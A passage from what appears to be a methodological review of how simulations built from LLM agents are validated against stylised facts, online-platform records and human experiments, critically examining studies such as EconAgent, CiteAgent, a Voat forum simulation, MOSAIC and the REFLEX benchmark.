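Both single passes had a p-value of 0.04. If there were no real effects, twelve independent tests would still produce at least two passes about 12% of the time, so only the result on losses is convincing.

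The crude rule-based baseline did better than any of the language models, but its rules came from the same theories as the test. Its success shows that the test can detect the behaviour, but not that its agents resemble investors. Li and colleagues did not compare either kind of agent with records of real people switching strategies. They also fed real prices into the simulation, so the agents could not affect the market, and the statistical test covers only one stage of a market. Still, if LLM agents rarely follow the majority or return to fundamentals, a market made up of them may lack the mechanism that produced realistic turbulence in the older model.

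### A simulated economy

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first simulated economies with LLM agents. Each month for 20 simulated years, 100 households simulated by GPT-3.5 decide how willing they are to work and what share of their money to spend. Wages and prices rise when goods are short and fall when there is a surplus.

Li and colleagues tested EconAgent against two textbook regularities. The Phillips curve says that wages tend to grow more slowly when unemployment is high, and Okun's law says that output tends to fall when unemployment rises. EconAgent produced statistically significant correlations of −0.619 for the Phillips curve and −0.918 for Okun's law. Li and colleagues report that no other set of agents they tried produced both patterns. Two rule-based alternatives produced a positive correlation for the Phillips curve instead of a negative one.

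The comparison is less favourable to LLM agents than it looks. The rule-based agents came from other simulators, where they partly reproduce these patterns, and they may have failed here because EconAgent's economy is simpler. Li and colleagues also checked only the sign of the correlation and did not compare its size with a figure for a real economy. With 20 yearly observations, a correlation of −0.62 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.2 to −0.8.

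Itkin later rebuilt this economy and found that the test of Okun's law can't distinguish realistic work decisions from random ones. Every household that works produces the same amount, so output depends almost entirely on how many households work. If the number out of work rises from 4 to 6 out of 100, output falls by about 2%, whatever the reason. Itkin replaced the households' work decisions with coin flips and got a correlation of −0.998, stronger than the one from GPT-3.5.

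The Phillips curve is a better test, because nothing in this economy links employment directly to wages. Simple agents fitted to households that work more when prices rise produced a correlation of −0.57, close to the original, while agents without this tendency produced almost no correlation. The size of the correlation is harder to interpret, since it went from −0.29 with 20 agents to −0.86 with 500. It also depended on the prompt. With agents fitted to DeepSeek's decisions, the correlation was −0.43 when the model answered directly and −0.73 when it reasoned first. When Itkin described inflation in more dramatic words, the correlation for direct answers was +0.04.

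Neither pattern was used for tuning, but the language model's training data surely covered both. The prompts also described falling wages as "deflation of the labor market", which makes a textbook response more likely. The same problem affects another of EconAgent's tests, in which a sentence about the national emergency of March 2020 made simulated unemployment surge, as real unemployment did in the United States. GPT-3.5's training data included text from that period, so the model may have been repeating accounts of what happened.

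### Growing a citation network

CiteAgent simulates how scientific papers cite each other. Ji, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research*, start from a real network of papers and add new ones in rounds that each represent five days. LLM agents play the authors, who choose collaborators, discuss and draft a paper, search for earlier work and decide what to cite. Ji and colleagues ran the simulation with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, and tested it for three patterns known from research on real citations.

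The first is a power law, in which the share of papers with k citations is proportional to k^−α, so a few papers receive a huge number of citations. Ji and colleagues fit the best power law to the simulated network and use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to decide whether it is plausible. They grew two networks to 5,000 papers each, and both fit a power law closely with all three language models. They grew a third from 165 papers to 1,000, and it did not fit well with GPT-3.5.

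However, the real starting papers made up 51% and 60% of the two larger networks, and only 17% of the third. This made a good fit easier to achieve in the larger networks, although Ji and colleagues found that the fit remained good when they randomised the starting links.

The search tool finds papers on the right topic and then puts the most cited ones first, so papers with many citations get more. This is very close to preferential attachment, a simple rule that network scientists have used since 1999 to generate power laws without any intelligent authors. When Ji and colleagues made the tool choose at random from relevant papers, the fit became worse and the most cited papers received fewer citations. This change had a larger effect than hiding citation counts from the agents. The ranking stage therefore supplied much of a pattern that the simulator was supposed to produce on its own.

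The second pattern is citational distortion, in which papers from leading scientific countries receive more citations than similar work from elsewhere. The published test uses a regression coefficient, β, which measures how closely citations follow the similarity of papers' content. A simulator passes if β is higher among leading countries than among all countries. CiteAgent passed, but so did a crude baseline in which a country's chance of being cited depended only on how many papers it had already published. The pattern disappeared when Ji and colleagues assigned countries to papers at random.

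They conclude that β is an unreliable sign of national bias, which is a useful result about the reference pattern. They then propose dividing a group of countries' share of citations by its share of papers, and find that by this measure their agents do not favour leading countries. This second finding is weaker evidence about real scientists, who may have prejudices that the agents lack.

The third pattern is a shrinking diameter. As real citation networks grow, the number of links separating typical papers tends to fall. Ji and colleagues measured the distance within which 90% of connected pairs of papers lie, and it fell over time in a network that GPT-3.5 agents had extended. The network also became denser, with the number of links growing roughly as the number of papers to the power 1.31. Ji and colleagues read the fall in distance from a plotted curve and report no baseline for it, so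 it is unclear whether the agents' choices were needed to produce it.

### Choosing facts that agents cannot act out

Cont noted that stylised facts are often too loose to tell one model from another, but also that it is hard to construct any process that has all of them. Matching the signs of three or four facts is therefore much weaker evidence for a simulator than matching the whole list, including the sizes of the effects.

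Itkin would also run a crude baseline before choosing the patterns, and drop any pattern the baseline reproduces. In EconAgent, that rules out Okun's law.

Fat tails and volatility clustering are safer reference patterns for LLM agents than the Phillips curve, because an agent is less able to reproduce them just by drawing on what it knows about economics. An agent playing a household can spend less when it hears that wages are falling, simply because it has learned that response from textbooks. An agent playing a trader can't produce fat tails alone, even if it knows about them, because they depend on everybody's orders and on how the price responds. These patterns are safer only if the evaluator also checks that the market's own rules don't produce them.

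## Tests against records of online platforms

Online platforms store almost everything their users write, so an evaluator can compare a simulated forum with a real one in much more detail than a short list of stylised facts allows.

### Thirty simulated months of Voat

Tomašević and colleagues ran their simulation of a Voat technology forum 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, changing only the random seed. They compared these runs with 30 separate 30-day periods of the real forum. The agents used Dolphin Mistral 24B, an uncensored model, because ordinary chatbots' replies tend to be too polite and agreeable for a place like Voat. Each agent had a profile with an education level, an age, interests, one of four right-of-centre political leanings and a level of toxicity. The agents had no memory of their own, and they shared links from a list of 1,000 that real Voat users had posted.

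A measure counted as matching if the 99% confidence intervals for the simulated and real averages overlapped. The table gives the averages for a 30-day period. Toxicity is an automated classifier's score from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Simulation | Voat | Intervals overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Different users | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| Users active per day | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
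| Comments | 904 | 733 | No |
| Posts and comments per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 | No |
| Toxicity | 0.143 | 0.119 | No |
| Users in the largest connected group | 406 | 414 | Yes |
| Share of that group in the core | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |
| Linked pairs who interact more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% | No |

Overlapping intervals are a lenient standard. Daily users count as a match under it, even though the simulation had 14% more of them than Voat and an ordinary significance test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.02. The evidence of a match is stronger for opening posts and different users, which would both pass an equivalence test with a margin of 15% of the Voat figure.

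However, those two matches are weak evidence about the agents, because they mainly show that the calibration still works on new months. A crude simulator with the right number of users and posts would also pass.

The number of comments per post is more informative. Voat averaged 1.07 in the ten calibration samples and about 1.29 in the 30 comparison periods. The simulation produced 1.52, so it missed a figure that the modellers had tried to reproduce. Tomašević and colleagues explain that the probability of commenting doesn't translate directly into a number of comments, because replies lead to more replies. An agent that is mentioned also gets an extra reply beyond its usual limit on actions. A test of single comments can't detect this kind of error.

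The simulated months are also too similar to each other. The standard deviation of the number of users was 170 across the real periods but only 30 across the simulated ones. For the number of comments, it was 263 and 46. This is expected because every run had the same settings, while the real periods came from different times in the forum's life. The simulation can therefore at best represent an average month, and a forum's owners could not use it to estimate how busy an unusually busy month might be.

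### Who talks to whom

To compare the structure of the two forums, Tomašević and colleagues linked two users whenever one had commented on something the other wrote. They divided the largest connected group into a core of well-connected users and a periphery of everyone else. Both forums had a core, but Voat's averaged 22 users and the simulation's averaged 80. On Voat, 5.5% of the possible pairs between core and periphery users were linked, compared with 2.0% in the simulation.

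The simulation lacked Voat's dominant users. In a typical period on Voat, the busiest 1% of users wrote 30% of the opening posts, compared with only 5% in the simulation. The agents' unequal action budgets guaranteed some inequality, but its size was still a useful test, which the simulator failed. One likely reason is that no agent could take more than ten actions per round. The agents' lack of memory may also matter, because it gives them less reason to keep returning to the same people.

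The comparison of the largest connected groups, which contained 66.5% of the simulated network and 85.3% of the Voat network, may be misleading. The simulated network has 610 members, the same as the number of users, while the Voat network has 486 members although the forum averaged 591 users. Tomašević and colleagues describe the definitions as identical, but the Voat network seems to leave out about 100 users, perhaps those who had no exchange with anybody. Adding them back lowers the Voat share to 70%, close to the simulated figure. The comparison of cores does not have this problem because it uses only the largest group.

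### Toxicity in the wrong place

Average toxicity was 20% too high in the simulation, but this figure combines two errors in opposite directions. Simulated opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were about 15% less toxic. On Voat, people mostly open with a fairly neutral post, and the hostility comes in the replies.

This would matter a lot to forum owners who want to reduce hostility with a new ranking. A ranking that hides toxic opening posts would remove a lot of toxicity in the simulation but little on the real forum, where opening posts contain little toxicity.

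The amount of toxicity also depends heavily on how the modellers described the agents. In a separate set of 10-day runs, neutral profiles cut average toxicity by 47%. Tomašević and colleagues say that their prompts produced the toxicity and that it did not emerge from the platform. They suggest that the profiles, the instructions for opening posts and the choice of links made those posts too confrontational. All three can be changed, but the team has not yet found settings that correct the toxicity and keep the other matches.

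The study's most impressive number, the similarity of topics, is probably its weakest evidence. An automated method found about 24 topics in each simulated run and 140 in a sample of 10,000 Voat threads, and classed 99.6% of the simulated topics as similar to at least one Voat topic. But the agents were sharing links from Voat, and their profiles listed interests such as electric vehicles and open source projects, so some similarity was likely. The score also doesn't measure how many of Voat's topics appear in the simulation. Voat has a topic on electric cars, so a simulator that discussed nothing else would score 100%.

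Tomašević and colleagues conclude that the simulation reproduces the forum's scale and themes better than its interactions. They call this small forum with short threads a favourable first test for agents without memory, and expect the mismatches would be worse in larger communities.

### Reddit threads about products

OASIS, a simulator from 2024, models much larger communities, with up to a million LLM agents, changing follower networks and a recommendation system. Its developers used it to study how information spreads and how groups become polarised. OASIS showed that simulations of this size were practical, which does not by itself mean that the discussions in them resemble real ones.

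To answer it for Reddit, Yu, Yu and colleagues, in *MiroBench*, collected 4,292 real threads about credit cards, laptops, phones, cameras and headphones. They gave simulators short product descriptions as starting points and compared the resulting threads with real ones on 12 measures in four families:

- Repetition, or how much the comments in a thread share the same wording or meaning.
- Storytelling, or how much of a thread consists of personal experiences.
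- Toxicity, including threats and obscenity.
- Structure, which covers variation in comment length, the depth of replies and the typical distance between two comments in the reply tree.

They used the same two significance tests as ThreadBench. They ran each test 60 times per simulator, once for each combination of the 12 measures and five products. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. SynthPAI generates discussions from invented user profiles.

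| Simulator | Mann-Whitney tests passed, out of 60 | Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 0 | 0 |
| SynthPAI | 10 | 0 |
| Simulator with revised prompts | 9 | 3 |

When Yu and colleagues compared real threads with other real threads, the threads passed the tests 95 to 97% of the time, or about 57 or 58 times out of 60. The tests therefore don't fail everything, but the size of the gaps matters more than the number of failures. For five language models, Yu and colleagues divided the distance between simulated and real threads by the typical distance between two sets of real threads. Most ratios were above 1, often by a large margin. Simulated threads differed most from real ones in repetition and structure and least in toxicity, perhaps because people are rarely abusive when they discuss headphones.

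An automatic search produced the revised prompts. In each of 12 rounds, a language model looked at where the simulated threads differed from real ones and proposed new instructions for the users' profiles and writing style. The search kept the instructions that reduced the differences most, and a final run with them was compared with real threads not used in the search. The gains were small. The revised simulator passed more tests than OASIS, though none for laptops, and on the Mann-Whitney test it did no better than SynthPAI, which had no such tuning.

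In one simulated thread, a student with an Apple Card asks whether the American Express Platinum card is worth its annual fee. Reply after reply says that the Platinum card has great perks but that a student on a budget should stay with the Apple Card. These replies come from an accountant, a freelance writer, and several people with "cashback" in their usernames. Any one of them would be plausible on Reddit, but replies in the real threads are more varied. People ask about eligibility, describe a claim they made, mention that a card isn't available in Canada, or just post a short reaction.

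Part of this difference may be because the simulators started from a product description, whereas a real thread starts with someone's particular problem, which gives people more specific things to discuss. Giving the simulators real opening posts would show how much this matters. The score of zero for OASIS also applies only to discussions about products. These tests do not cover the spread of information, which OASIS was designed to study.

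### Imitating individual users on X

Much of the evidence that simulated users are realistic comes from a single stage, in which a model has to write what a particular person would write. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested this stage with political posts and replies from X in English and German. They used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and either gave it examples in the prompt or fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the users' own messages.

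Münker and colleagues compared each generated message with the one the person wrote. One of their measures, BLEU, scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.02 to 0.24 for English replies, but only from 0.005 to 0.02 for German ones. They think the difference is probably because language models learn from much more English text than German. They also had about 18 million English replies to draw on and fewer than 200,000 German ones. They recommend using a simulator only in settings where it has been validated, and the gap between the languages supports this.

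A second model predicted whether a user would reply to a post at all. It was right about 97% of the time in English and 70% in German. The English result is less impressive than it looks, because half of the posts in the test were ones the user had replied to, whereas real users ignore nearly all the posts they see.

Suppose somebody reads 200 posts a day and replies to one. The English model correctly recognised about 97% of replies, but it also predicted a reply to about 2.8% of the ignored posts. On those 200 posts, it would predict

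1 × 0.97 + 199 × 0.028 ≈ 6.5 replies

An agent that uses these predictions directly would therefore reply six or seven times as often as the person it imitates. A forum full of such agents would be far too busy, even though the model makes the right decision 97% of the time. The modellers could correct this by lowering the reply rate, but they would discover the problem only by checking the total number of replies.

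The study covers only very active users and single messages, so it can't show how a conversation develops. Münker and colleagues propose treating the accuracy of a simulator's components as a confidence score for its overall results. These scores help identify a bad component, but a high score doesn't put a limit on the simulator's overall error, as the reply example shows.

*Simulating conversations on social media with generative agent-based models* (2025) uses a rule-based model to decide who interacts with whom and what position each person takes, and then a language model to write the text. The conversations resembled human ones on several measures of style but differed in how predictable the text was. In a simulator like this, the language model controls only the wording, so any realism in the number of replies or the shape of the threads comes from the rules.

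### Trying out moderation policies

In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) used a simulated social network to compare ways of fighting false news. To check the simulator against people first, they surveyed 204 participants about their lives and opinions, built an agent with GPT-4o from each person's answers, and showed the same 30 posts to the people and the agents.

| Average reactions per post | People | Agents | p-value |
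|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 5.74 | 3.57 | 0.19 |
| Shares | 1.64 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Comments | 3.23 | 5.10 | 0.30 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents' behaviour closely mirrors people's, mainly because the differences in likes and comments are not statistically significant. But the agents shared about half as often as people and commented 58% more, and the test was too imprecise to show whether the two groups behave alike. For likes per post, the 90% interval runs from half a like more by agents to almost five fewer, when people gave fewer than six in total. The comparison is also a stage test, because everyone reacted to a fixed set of posts and nobody's reaction affected what others saw.

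Liu and colleagues also compared the whole network with two known patterns. One is that a few users attract most of the attention. The simulation reproduced this, although less strongly than real networks. They suspect that the feed caused it by showing users more from the accounts they follow.

The other pattern is that false news spreads faster and further than true news, as a 2018 study of Twitter found. The simulation failed to reproduce it. In the runs without fact-checking, agents shared true stories more often than false ones with all three language models tested. The false stories, about 10% of the total, received two shares with GPT-4o, two with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none with DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues report this as a difference between agents and people, and suggest that safety training makes the agents reluctant to pass on doubtful claims.

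For a study of moderation, this is probably the worst pattern to miss, because a policy against false news can't show much benefit if hardly anybody shares false news to begin with. Even so, Liu and colleagues conclude that all three of their policies suppress misinformation and increase engagement with true stories. The policies were community notes written by the agents, checks by a separate language model acting as a third party, and a combination of the two.

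Their own counts only partly support this. The next table adds up the likes, shares and comments for the third-party checks.

| Language model | False stories, no checks | False stories, with checks | True stories, no checks | True stories, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 | 736 | 6,460 | 14,489 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 374 | 346 | 6,939 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 | 349 | 1,120 | 13,508 |

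Engagement with false stories rose with every model. True stories gained more reactions than false ones, which widened the gap between them, but false stories' share of all reactions still rose with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Community notes, by contrast, reduced reactions to false stories with two of the three models.

The Claude result is especially odd because reactions to true stories rose twelvefold even though the third-party checker did not correctly identify a single false story in that run. Catching false news can't have caused the increase. The agents' instructions may have differed between the conditions, or the results may vary a lot by chance from run to run. Repeated runs with different seeds, as in the Voat study, would help to distinguish these explanations.

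The checks do not support the policy conclusions, because they don't show that agents respond to a fact-check as people would or that the response spreads through a network in the same way. They show only that agents react to posts roughly as people do, with large uncertainty, and that the network reproduces one general pattern. The simulation is better evidence about populations of LLM agents. That evidence may become useful as more social media accounts run on language models.

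### What platform records leave out

Public platform records rarely show who saw what, which is the most serious limit on even a careful comparison with them. They include the replies to a post but not the people who read it without replying. Tomašević and colleagues could not observe reading in the Voat data, so they guessed how often agents read and search. Münker and colleagues assumed that a user who did not reply to a post had decided not to, although many users may never have seen it. Their model may therefore have partly learned which posts reached a user rather than which ones the user wanted to answer.

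Two simulators can match the same records and still disagree about the effect of a policy. Suppose hostile posts on the real forum get two replies on average. In simulator A, 50 people see each hostile post and each replies with probability 4%. In simulator B, 200 people see it and each replies with probability 1%. Both produce an average of two replies, so the forum's owners can't use that average to determine which simulator is right, however many posts they measure. If they try a ranking that shows each hostile post to at most 50 people, simulator A predicts no change in replies to hostile posts, while simulator B predicts a fall of three quarters.

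A platform's rule for choosing what people see is often unknown too. The simulated Voat ranks posts by total reactions, and Tomašević and colleagues note that this may affect how strongly activity concentrates on a few users. They propose repeating the runs with other rankings. X adapts its feed to each user and can change it at any time. Münker and colleagues include such a feed in their mathematical description of a social network, but they fit only the users' behaviour to data. If a simulated forum has the wrong number of dominant users, the cause could be the agents or the feed.

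A platform's records also cover only one history. The 30 Voat periods all come from one forum, and neighbouring months probably share some regular users and news. The 30 periods therefore contain less information than 30 independent forums would, and the published intervals may understate the uncertainty about Voat's averages.

A platform's history can depend on events outside it. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) studies toxicity on Voat in connection with Reddit's bans. People whose communities Reddit had banned could move to Voat and bring their habits with them. A simulator that doesn't include Reddit has no such arrivals unless the modellers add them by hand. If it is tuned to the months before a ban, it might fail to reproduce the months after, even if its agents were perfect.

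Old public records have another disadvantage for testing LLM agents, because the model may have been trained on the same threads. The forum's owners can avoid this problem by using records they have never published. They can also log which posts each user sees, which is no longer possible for Voat because the site has closed. If they start logging before they next change the ranking, they can measure how the change affects exposure and replies, and then check whether the simulator reproduces both effects.

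## Tests against experiments run with people

Platform records show what people did under the conditions that happened to exist on a site, whereas in an experiment researchers set the conditions. They randomly assign people to a treatment group or a control group, and the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the treatment effect. An evaluator can run both conditions in a simulator and check whether the treatment has the same effect there as it did in the experiment.

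### Effects are harder to match than levels

Suppose 12% of replies on the real forum are hostile under the old ranking and 9% under the new one. Simulator A produces 11% under both. Its figures are within 2 points of the real ones, but it predicts that the new ranking has no effect. Simulator B produces 20% and 17%. Both figures are 8 points too high, but the error cancels when the owners subtract one from the other, so B predicts the 3-point drop exactly and is the better simulator for choosing a ranking.

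Matching levels is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for matching an effect. It is also easier, because most effects are small compared with the levels they change. A simulator can get a level right even if its agents ignore the treatment, but to get the effect right, its agents have to respond to the treatment as people do.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated answers. Their main data came from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries that tested 11 ways of changing climate beliefs and behaviour. Three small language models received each participant's profile and predicted that person's answers. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two ordinary regression models fitted to human data. All outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 100.

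| Average error | Language models | Regression models |
|---|---|---|
| In a person's answer | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 23.0 to 23.7 points |
| In a treatment effect | 8.7 to 9.4 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting answers and about half as good at predicting effects. Li and Ji then selected prompts using only the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. Adding examples from similar respondents produced the most realistic answers from all three models, but it made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error in the estimated effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

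A different prompt, which had the models reason from values to beliefs to norms, improved the effect estimates in eight of the nine combinations. But it also made one static pattern much less realistic. GPT-4o-mini's simulated people acted far too consistently with their beliefs, with a correlation of 0.75 between belief and action, compared with 0.11 among real participants.

These simulated people never interacted, so the study tests individual answers and not a system.

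### Thirty classic experiments

To test interacting agents, Zheng and colleagues turned 30 published experiments into a benchmark called REFLEX. One task is about whether people contribute more to a common fund when they can punish each other. Another is about whether a comment that starts with one upvote attracts more. Each task has 4 to 16 agents, most of which act over several rounds, and comes in versions that differ in a single factor, such as whether punishment is possible. Agents see only what a participant in their position would see. The program scores only their actions, not their statements about human behaviour in general.

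Zheng and colleagues ran every task with eight language models and five samples of participants, whose profiles came from a personality survey. This gave 1,200 simulated effects, and they compared the sign of each with the original study. Their net directional score is

score = share of effects in the right direction − share in the reverse direction

An effect of zero counts towards neither share. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a simulator whose effects were pure noise would average about 0. In a separate test, the same models predicted the direction of each experiment's effect from a description of the experiment, without simulating anything.

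| Language model | Score when predicting | Score when simulating |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.847 | 0.453 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.800 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.753 | 0.287 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.713 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.707 | 0.260 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.680 | 0.307 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.647 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.533 | 0.140 |

GLM-5.3, the best simulator tested, got an average of 19.8 of the 30 effects right, reversed 6.2 (about one in five) and showed no effect in the other 4.

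Zheng and colleagues interpret the gap between the columns as a failure to turn knowledge into action. I would put less weight on the size of that gap because the prediction test is easy. The expected effect is positive in 27 of the 30 tasks, so always predicting an increase would score (27 − 3)/30 = 0.80, and only GLM-5.3 scored higher. This strategy doesn't help in the simulation test, where the score depends on what the agents do.

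The simulation scores are poor in absolute terms, and Zheng and colleagues checked that the tasks allow better ones. They had GLM-5.3 write fixed decision rules for the agents, and agents following these rules scored 0.853. This shows that the right effects were attainable, but it isn't a fair comparison between rules and LLM agents, because GLM-5.3 knew how each environment worked when it wrote the rules.

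Asking a language model for a prediction also takes much less computation than running a simulation. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, gave GPT the designs of 276 field experiments from economics journals and asked it to pick each true conclusion from three options. It was right on 78% of 1,261 conclusions, but it almost always failed on 18% of them, often ones about ethnicity or social norms. Anyone who wants only the direction of an effect should therefore include a direct prediction from the simulator's own language model among the baselines, to check whether simulating the agents makes the answer worse. Either method may look better than it is if the model has memorized the published result.

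### Where the simulated effects went wrong

Results varied greatly between fields, although some fields have only three tasks.

| Field | Tasks | Score when predicting | Score when simulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets, reputation and labour | 3 | 0.992 | 0.533 |
| Social psychology and groups | 6 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| Behavioural economics | 7 | 0.839 | 0.300 |
| Political economy | 4 | 0.750 | 0.244 |
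| Culture and norms | 3 | 0.717 | 0.150 |
| Networks and communication | 7 | 0.596 | 0.011 |

The score of 0.011 for networks and communication is the most worrying for a simulated forum, since it is no better than chance.

One of the network tasks tests whether a behaviour spreads further when people's contacts know each other. In the original experiment it did, because people often adopted the behaviour only after hearing about it from several contacts. In one simulated run, half of the agents who heard about the behaviour adopted it, in both the clustered and the random network. But all 14 potential adopters in the random network heard about it, compared with only eight in the clustered one, where the four agents who could have passed it on to the rest declined to adopt. So the random network finished with seven adopters and the clustered one with four. A test that measured only the adoption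 rate among agents who had heard about the behaviour would have found no difference between the two networks.

In the run that Zheng and colleagues describe, the upvoting task failed because all 12 readers upvoted the comment whether it started at −1, 0 or +1, so the starting score had no effect. They suspect that training models to please users makes the models upvote everything.

In a third task, agents harvest a shared resource, and the treatment lets everyone see how much each agent takes. The agents took so much in the first two rounds that only 4 or 5% of the stock remained in either condition. Being watched might have restrained them in later rounds, but by then almost nothing was left. Zheng and colleagues rightly say that the result is not clear evidence that the treatment has no effect.

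The punishment task shows that the agents can sometimes get an effect right. Without punishment, contributions in one run fell from 46% of the agents' money to nothing in five rounds. With punishment, they settled at 56%. Across all models and samples, the effect had the right sign in 36 of 40 runs and the wrong sign in none.

Small changes in wording affected the score more than switching from the worst model to the best. Zheng and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to test five versions of the instruction that tells agents to play a role, all with roughly the same meaning. The score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593.

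Doubling the number of agents raised the score to 0.520, as did telling GLM-5.3 its own prediction beforehand. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the gain from the prediction runs from −0.027 to 0.233, so the benefit could still be substantial.

### Do errors build up along the way?

Zheng and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how many steps separate the treatment from the outcome. At level 1, the treatment directly changes what agents see or earn. At level 2, it works through one response by another agent or the environment. At level 3, the outcome builds up in the group over several rounds, and at level 4 it depends on strategic expectations, on combining information or on passing knowledge along. Averaging the published task scores gives:

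| Level | Tasks | Average score when simulating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.08 |

In their regression, each extra level lowers the standardised effect, measured in the expected direction, by about half a standard deviation, as we would expect if errors accumulate from step to step.

Other explanations fit the same figures, so this is not proof. Long-chain experiments may have weaker effects. A weak effect is more likely to come out with the wrong sign by chance, so even a perfect simulator would score lower on those tasks. Many level 4 tasks also require agents to search together or pool scattered information, which may be hard for LLM agents however many steps are involved. The 1,200 runs cover only 30 tasks, and scores vary a lot within each level. At level 2, they range from −0.80 to 0.90.

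One of the trajectories that Zheng and colleagues publish even shows an error that was present from the first round and did not grow. Agents in a network try to choose colours that differ from their neighbours', which should be easier when the network has some long-range links. The simulated effect of these links was −0.17 in the first round and about −0.16 in the last.

To observe errors accumulating, researchers would need records of what people believed and did at each step, which the original studies don't have. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the bias cascade as an explanation, without claiming to have measured it. They also assigned the levels by hand, though they based them on the task descriptions, not the results. A more direct experiment would vary the number of steps within one task. Researchers could also replay recorded human choices for the first few rounds,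 let the agents take over, and see how quickly the outcomes diverge.

### Human totals from the wrong decisions

A simulator can also come close to matching the results of a human group even if its agents don't make decisions as people do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. After each round, players learn what their neighbours chose and earned.

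The simulation used the networks from the human experiment. One was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the neighbours changed every round. The prompts labelled the two choices green and brown to make the famous game harder to recognise.

Nine openly available models behaved very differently on the grid. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its overall cooperation was closest to the human data, so that match is partly a result of selection. Cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and the levels in the two fixed networks were similar. The table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

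| Condition | People | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents' average cooperation was close enough to people's for the curves to look alike, but with fixed neighbours it was 8 or 9 points lower. A bigger problem is that the agents reproduced the direction of the effect of fixing neighbours in only one of the two networks. People cooperated about 8 points more in both networks when their neighbours stayed the same. The agents cooperated 5 points more on the grid but 5 points less in the uneven network. These averages include the early rounds, when cooperation was still falling, so they may not show what happens once it settles.

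Individual decisions show why such reversals are possible. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely a player was to cooperate, given the player's previous move and how many neighbours had cooperated. Among people, this probability followed roughly a straight line as the number of cooperating neighbours rose, with separate lines for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. The agents' curves were often steeper and less regular. For agents on the grid who had just defected, the slope had the opposite sign from people's. For those who had just cooperated, the simulated probabilities were typically off by about 40 percentage points.

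They also built a crude baseline in which every player cooperates at random with the average human probability. In two conditions, the baseline matched the human spread of individual cooperation rates more closely than the LLM agents did. The LLM agents matched it more closely in the uneven network with changing neighbours. The baseline had the advantage of being set to the human average, but its players have no strategy.

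Replacing 20% of the agents with players who choose at random brought some results closer to the human data. On the grid, the error after cooperation fell from 0.40 to 0.26. Most of the mismatch in decision rules remained, so a lack of noise can't fully explain it.

A simulation with the wrong rules could still be good enough for a rough forecast of cooperation in the same game. It would not be good enough for planning a campaign that persuades a few people to cooperate in the hope that their neighbours will follow, because the simulation gets wrong how people respond to their neighbours' cooperation.

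### Replicating first and predicting second

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) proposes a two-stage protocol. Modellers first find the simplest kind of agent that reproduces the results of a published experiment, then change the experiment and use the same agents to predict what people would do. Cross and colleagues tried this on two studies, with GPT-4o playing every participant.

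The first study, from 2016, is about punishing on someone else's behalf. A participant watches a stranger keep $10 instead of sharing it and can pay $2 to take $6 away from the stranger. A new player, who knows whether the participant punished the stranger, then decides how much money to entrust to the participant. In the human experiment, players trusted punishers more, and punishers were more trustworthy.

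The simplest agents punished every time, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. Giving the agents different personalities fixed this, but they still trusted punishers and non-punishers equally. They trusted punishers more only after Cross and colleagues asked them, in an added prompt, what kind of person the other player was. The agents then sent punishers 50% of their money and non-punishers 41%. The difference was in the same direction as among people, who sent 62% and 45%, but about half as large.

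The second study, from 2014, had groups of four contribute to a common fund for six rounds. In one condition players could gossip about each other, and in another they could also vote to exclude someone. The agents from the first study reproduced three of six findings, or five with an added prompt about strategy. The table shows the average total contribution, out of a possible 60 points.

| Condition | People | Agents with strategy prompt |
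|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 17.5 | 12.5 |
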